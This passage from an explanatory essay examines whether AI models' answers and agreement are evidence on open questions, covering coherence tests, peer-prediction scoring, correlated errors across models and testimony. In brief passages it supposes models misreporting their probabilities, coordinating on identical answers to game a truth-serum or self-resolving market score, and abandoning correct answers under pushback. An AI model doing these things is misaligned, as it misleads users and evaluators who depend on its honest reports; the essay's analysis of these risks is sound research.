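All 16 combinations failed this test, but the failures were often small. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a patient's true condition if they knew the model's decision as well as its stated probability. On average, knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16. Random variation could explain some of the improvement, because the probability and the decision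 came from separate conversations. Two noisy readings of the same judgement predict better than one, even if the model leaves nothing out of its stated probability.

A second test is whether choices follow the stated probabilities. As the stated probability of disease rises, a model should move towards choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. In nine combinations, the model clearly did this at every step. In six others, the results were compatible with this pattern but less clear. Llama violated the rule on the fever task.

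The researchers also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. The overall chance of disease should equal the average of the chances for each type of patient, weighted by how common each type is. If half of all patients exercise, with a 10% risk, and half don't, with a 30% risk, the overall risk must be 20%. The models' probabilities typically violated this rule by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true risks. Models that did well on the tests of choices didn't always do well on this one.

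The first of these tests needs an answer key, the patients' true conditions, but the other two can be used on open questions. For example, researchers could ask a model how likely a disputed policy is to raise employment, ask separately whether a government should adopt it, and check whether the model's support for adoption grows with the probability. This would be harder to do for a question like whether numbers exist, because it is harder to think of a decision that depends on the answer.

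Passing the coherence tests would not show that the probabilities are right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 90% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and nine of the events happen. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 and the second's is 0.73, where lower is better. Yet both sets of probabilities obey the same rules, and both forecasters can bet exactly as their probabilities imply. If the events never resolved, we could not use coherence tests to decide which forecaster to trust.

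Yamin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own method. A model that passes their test behaves like a rational decision-maker who holds the probabilities it states, but a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting its probabilities.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Agreement between forecasts is a poor substitute for a known outcome. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This is mildly reassuring, but AI forecasting systems usually run on one of a few commercial models and can read the same web pages, so they might agree because they share a mistake.

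Some scoring methods use other people's answers more carefully. The economist Dražen Prelec introduced one in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. Respondents therefore gain by giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

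This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Suppose those who accept a claim expect 50% of respondents to accept it, while those who reject it expect only 30% to. Someone who accepts the claim will think the rejecters' lower guesses pull the average prediction down to about 39%, so they expect "accept" to be surprisingly common and to earn ln(50/39). Someone who rejects the claim expects "reject" to be surprisingly common.

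| Respondent's real view | Expected score for answering "accept" | Expected score for answering "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim | 0.26 | −0.17 |
| Rejects the claim | −0.15 | 0.10 |

Each respondent expects to score best by answering honestly if the others do too. The method also assumes a large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same information. The score is calculated without the true answer, so it can reward sincere answers that are wrong.

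A later method, from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), uses the same information to pick the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people may wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. If 35% say no when the average prediction was 25%, the method correctly picks "no". It works here because the informed minority also knows what the majority believes, but an open question may have no informed minority.

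*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay traders without knowing the outcome. Traders state probabilities one after another, and each can see all the earlier ones. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, it pays most traders according to how close their probabilities were to the last one. The last probability stands in for the outcome because that trader has seen the most information. Since nobody knows who will be last, each trader has a reason to report honestly if the others do.

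Both methods rely on respondents having different information. Suppose that ten models learned from text in which a few prolific columnists made a failed policy look successful. One of the models has also weighed the academic studies and gives the policy a 20% chance of having worked. The other nine say 90%, and one of them reports last. If *p* is a model's probability and *r* the last one reported, the payment is

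*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*).

The better-informed model receives −1.47 and the others receive −0.33. If the true outcome had settled the market, the better-informed model would have received −0.22 and the others −2.30. The market therefore penalizes the model closest to the truth. If this result is predictable, that model will do better by also reporting 90%.

Bayesian truth serum has a related problem. If a hundred replies from one model all give the same answer and correctly predict that the others will too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so every answer scores ln 1, or 0, whether it is true or false. Using models from different companies would help only as far as their errors differ. On economic questions, models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

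Money also gives people a reason to answer honestly, but it may not give models one. Developers could give models a reason by training them on the score, but the models might then learn to agree with each other instead of reporting what their evidence supports. If every model in a self-resolving market always states 90%, none can score higher by changing only its own answer. People can coordinate this way too, but models that share training and receive the same prompt can do it without communicating.

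Researchers could measure the problem by running these methods on questions that have since resolved and comparing each model's score with its Brier score. They could also have human experts with access to unpublished results make the last report in the market. The models could then score higher by predicting what those experts would report than by agreeing with each other, but the method would again depend on asking experts.

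## When a model's answer is evidence about the question

People usually treat agreement among experts as a reason to believe what the experts agree on. A model's answer, or agreement among fifteen models, could be the same kind of reason, but only if it meets the conditions that make expert agreement good evidence.

### Why agreement among experts counts

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about votes between two options. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

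In the earlier example, 60 of 100 independent experts said yes, each was right 55% of the time, and the odds came to about 55 to 1. If each is right 60% of the time instead, each of the 20 surplus yes votes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1.

Suppose instead that all 100 experts copied their answer from one textbook, which is right 60% of the time. If the textbook says yes, they will all say yes, but the odds that yes is correct are only 1.5 to 1. The unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than the split one, though someone who saw only the votes would probably think the opposite.

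Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the theorem to people who consult several AI systems. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and split 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 0.845, because only the two-vote margin matters. They also show that good panels often disagree. With 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, both sides get at least two votes about 61% of the time. A panel that hardly ever disagrees is therefore suspicious, unless the questions are very easy.

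There is also a "fundamental tension" between competence and independence, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems*. One reason is that experts become competent by studying the same evidence, so if that evidence is misleading, it can mislead all of them.

Jury theorems such as Condorcet's also assume that one of the options is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out. That assumption holds for the question of who composed the *Iliad*. But if there are no moral facts, no expert can be right 60% of the time about the ethics of eating animals, so the theorem doesn't apply.

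Votes also leave out the experts' reasons. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is probably based on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions:

1. The experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts.
2. Several different lines of evidence appear to support the same conclusion.
3. The people who agree are socially diverse.

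The conditions help rule out other explanations, such as luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front. Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed about safe doses but hid their disagreement, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves.

The first condition is hard to meet in philosophy because philosophers disagree about which methods to use. For models, the third is harder to meet. When five models all chose physicalism in January 2025, they might each have weighed the arguments well, but they might also have learned from the same text or had similar post-training. If developers all train their models to be neutral about abortion, the models' agreement resembles the geneticists' united front, because the models would agree whatever the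 truth was.

### What fifteen models are worth

Suppose the errors of *n* models all have the same variance, *v*, and any two models' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *N* independent models it would be *v*/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative, which is the formula that the worked forecast used for groups of similar models:

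*N* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.6, fifteen models are equivalent to 15/9.4, or about 1.6, independent opinions. Adding more models barely helps, because that number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.67 here.

If all fifteen answer yes and each is right 60% of the time, the odds that yes is correct are 1.5^15, or about 440 to 1, if we treat them as independent, but only about 1.9 to 1 if we treat them as 1.6 opinions. The second figure is only a rough guide, because *N* describes the precision of an average, not the reliability of a vote.

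Asking the same model repeatedly is usually even less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised their worth from 1.116 to 1.123 independent ratings.

The formula needs the correlation between models' errors, not their answers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that correct answers naturally converge because most tasks have a single solution. The two correlations are easy to confuse. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses how much five models' answers varied together to estimate that they count as about 1.6 independent evaluations. By that method, five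 perfect models would count as exactly one, because they would always agree.

### Measured correlations

Several researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt and compared their choices with existing labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked models for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions that had already resolved. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

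| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety dataset | The same three | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 |

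Using models from different companies makes little difference. On the first dataset, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Better models also seem to share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%. The rate was higher for more accurate pairs, even when the models came from different companies. (It is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as *r* in the formula.)

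Spiro's figure is probably too high for this purpose. He defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast on a question. If half of the events happen and two forecasters pick random numbers between 40% and 60%, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training, but leaving out the questions where this was most likely hardly changed the result.

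Wrong labels could inflate the figures for the best models too. If two models are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 5% of the labels are wrong, their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.45. Most of their shared apparent errors will be cases where both are right and the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference, but they tested this on the small models, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

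Kohli's results show the effect of shared errors more directly. If the nine models had made errors independently, their accuracy implies that their unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. They were actually wrong 9.1% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, while the majority answer was right only 63.1% of the time when the models disagreed.

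Kohli estimates that people are about twice as independent as models, with a panel of ten people equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions. But the correct answer in his data is whatever most people chose, which hides the mistakes that most people share. The true gap between people and models may therefore be smaller.

A vote among models may be no better than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Confidence doesn't reliably expose such errors. In a small exploratory test of GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that both gave their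 shared wrong answers with high confidence.

Votes work better on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models judge 12 candidate answers to each of a set of reasoning problems. Agreement between models picked out correct answers better than the other methods tested that didn't have access to the solution, and the study attributes this to errors being less correlated. One likely reason is that a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong will often disagree. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether physicalism is true, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

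### What carries over to open questions

These correlations were all measured on questions with accepted answers. Nobody can measure error correlations on open questions directly, because identifying an error requires knowing the answer. The correlation might be higher on open questions, where the evidence is weaker and so the slant of the training text may matter more. But models take opposite sides on some disputed questions, so they don't all share an error on those questions.

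One benefit of using several models can be calculated without an answer key. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard result about averaging probabilities:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the probabilities.

If two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event and it happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average probability, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two probabilities, and it would have been the same if the event had not happened. Averaging ten models' probabilities for physicalism therefore gives a lower expected squared error than picking one of the ten at random, unless all ten probabilities are the same.

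Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, tested this on 113 questions about events in 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4's differed more. Grok was only the third most accurate of the five models tested, but removing it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the combination's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample is too small for the exact numbers to be reliable, but anyone consulting several models should probably choose ones whose answers have differed in the past.

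A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how competent the models are on open questions. The formula can't measure this, because it corrects only for dependence.

### The argument from predictability

If researchers can predict what a model will say, it is natural to wonder what anyone learns by asking. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The training text and the developer's rules determine the model's answer, apart from the prompt and chance.
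2. We know what the text and the rules are.
3. Anything that follows from what we already know gives us no new evidence.
4. So the model's answer gives us no new evidence.

The second premise is false in practice. Most developers don't publish their training text, and nobody could read all of it if they did. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model, which is tiny by commercial standards, on 52 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 300 years to read that much without a break. The model's answer is therefore evidence about what the text contains, which is in turn evidence about the question.

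But if a model's answer depends on the truth only through its training text, it can't contain more information about the truth than that text does. It will usually contain less, because training distorts the proportions in that text and, as experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest, gives little weight to whether a document cites respected institutions.

The third premise confuses what follows from our knowledge with what we have already worked out. Most people know the rules of arithmetic that determine the product of 7,919 and 6,841, but they still learn something when a calculator gives them the answer. Anyone who does the multiplication correctly can predict that answer exactly, and it is right. Similarly, a model might draw a conclusion from published studies that nobody has yet combined.

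These replies don't refute the whole argument. By Bayes' theorem, an answer that we expected with probability *q* can multiply our probability for a claim by at most 1/*q*. If we think a claim is 50% likely and are 95% sure that the model will endorse it, its endorsement can raise our probability to at most 52.6%. An unexpected rejection could change it far more. Anyone who can forecast a model's answer well should therefore expect to learn little from it.

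A predictable answer can still be evidence, because the forecast may already contain that evidence. Someone who expects a reliable calculator to display 56 has good reason to believe that the answer is 56 before they press the button. A broken calculator that always displays 56 is just as predictable, but its display is not evidence of anything. An answer is evidence only if it would have been different had the truth been different. A model trained to survey both sides of every dispute fails this test because, like the broken calculator, it would respond the same way whatever the truth was.

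It is hard to check whether a model's answer is evidence about an open question, because we can't observe what the model would say if the truth were different. But we can check whether its answer responds to sound evidence. For example, we could give the model a strong new study and a worthless one, and see whether only the strong study changes its answer.

A model may also give an argument for its answer, which people can judge for themselves. If the argument is new and good, it doesn't matter whether anyone could have predicted the conclusion. But models can write fluently for either side, so a persuasive argument is weak evidence if the same model would have argued the opposite view just as persuasively. It is safer to ask for the strongest arguments on each side and compare them.

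### Is a model's answer testimony?

People often believe an expert without checking the arguments, because they trust the person. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a post by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, argues that this trust doesn't carry over to text from a language model.

When someone makes an assertion, they stake some of their reputation on it. Others can track how often they are right, ask what they meant and how they know, and trace claims back to their sources. If Bob says that Alice cheats and Carol says she lies, it matters whether both got their claims from Eve. According to TsviBT, text from a model has nobody behind it who has investigated the matter and will answer for the claim. Such text also tends to be "less surprising" than human writing, because models learn from what people have already written.

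The post is mainly about people who publish a model's text as their own, but the point about sources also applies to people who question a model themselves. A historian can trace a claim through footnotes and discover that ten books rely on one letter. When ten models agree, there is usually no such trail, so a reader can't tell whether the agreement comes from many sources or one.

Some commenters object that models do investigate, since they can run code, look things up and correct themselves. A user can also ask a model follow-up questions. But its replies are less useful than an expert's if it abandons a correct answer whenever someone objects, or if its explanations of its own behaviour are mostly guesswork. Earlier sections described evidence of both.

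The best reply in the comments is that the value of some texts doesn't depend on who wrote them. The commenter imagines two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The other contains Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both, the counterexample would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless.

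Most answers to open questions fall somewhere between the counterexample and the veterans' accounts. An argument about personal identity is close to the counterexample, because readers have everything they need to assess it. The claim "most specialists find this argument unconvincing" is closer to the veterans' accounts. A bare verdict, such as "physicalism is probably true", gives the reader nothing to check.

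A model's verdict can still be evidence without being testimony. People trust a thermometer because they have tested it, even though it has no reputation at stake. A model's record could support its verdicts in the same way. However, that record comes only from questions that have answers, so people can't test a model on open questions the way they can test a thermometer on the kind of temperatures they will later measure with it.

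### Trusting what works on checkable questions

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a way around this problem that is meant for AI systems far more capable than people. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought.

Developers would first train several such systems to reason in different ways. One might be trained to rely heavily on intuitions, and another to favour simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The systems might also differ in how they generalise from empirical questions to other kinds. Developers would then test them all on questions with checkable answers, in fields like mathematics, physical science and forecasting, put philosophical questions to the systems that did best, and trust the answers.

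One argument for the plan is that people seem to know things that nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. Evolution selected for abilities that helped people survive and reproduce, and those abilities turned out to be useful for philosophy too.

Bentham's Bulldog also has doubts. Finding simple theories that fit the data may be the best way to reason about checkable questions but not about ethics. Good reasoning might also just make a system's views more consistent without correcting any wrong moral intuitions. He gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs that settle major moral questions correctly.

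How much the plan would achieve depends on how strongly skill on checkable questions correlates with skill on uncheckable ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and developers train ten systems whose skills follow a bell curve. The best system on checkable questions should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on those, but only about 0.46 above average on the uncheckable ones. If the correlation is zero, that system should be only average at philosophy. Nobody can measure this correlation, because that would require an answer key for the uncheckable questions.

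Researchers could at least measure how well skill carries over from one checkable field to another, for example by testing whether the systems that do best at mathematics and physics also make the best forecasts. The study of 500 questions about scientific results gives some reason for caution, because it found that scientific reasoning ability did not reliably translate into good forecasts. Even perfect scores in every checkable field would not fully settle which system to trust on other questions. Two systems could reason identically about physics but give different weight to moral intuitions, and their physics answers would not show which one to trust about the ethics of eating animals.

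The post describes another plan that doesn't depend on this kind of transfer. Philosophers would grade AI systems on their reasoning rather than their conclusions. The systems that came out best would grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. But the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the grading would never decide between them.

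Bentham's Bulldog therefore places some hope in convergence, since agreement among systems built in very different ways would be evidence that their answer is true. Agreement among experts is valuable for the same reason and has the same weakness. Systems that reason differently may still have learned their starting intuitions from the same text. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, either. When Kohli told his nine models to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

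Agreement between models would be more convincing if they had learned from different text. Developers could divide the training data by language or period, train a separate model on each part, and ask all of them the same question. If the models still agreed, the influence of a few prolific authors or one country's newspapers would be an unlikely explanation. But the models could still agree because of an error common to all human writing, which no division of the text would reveal.
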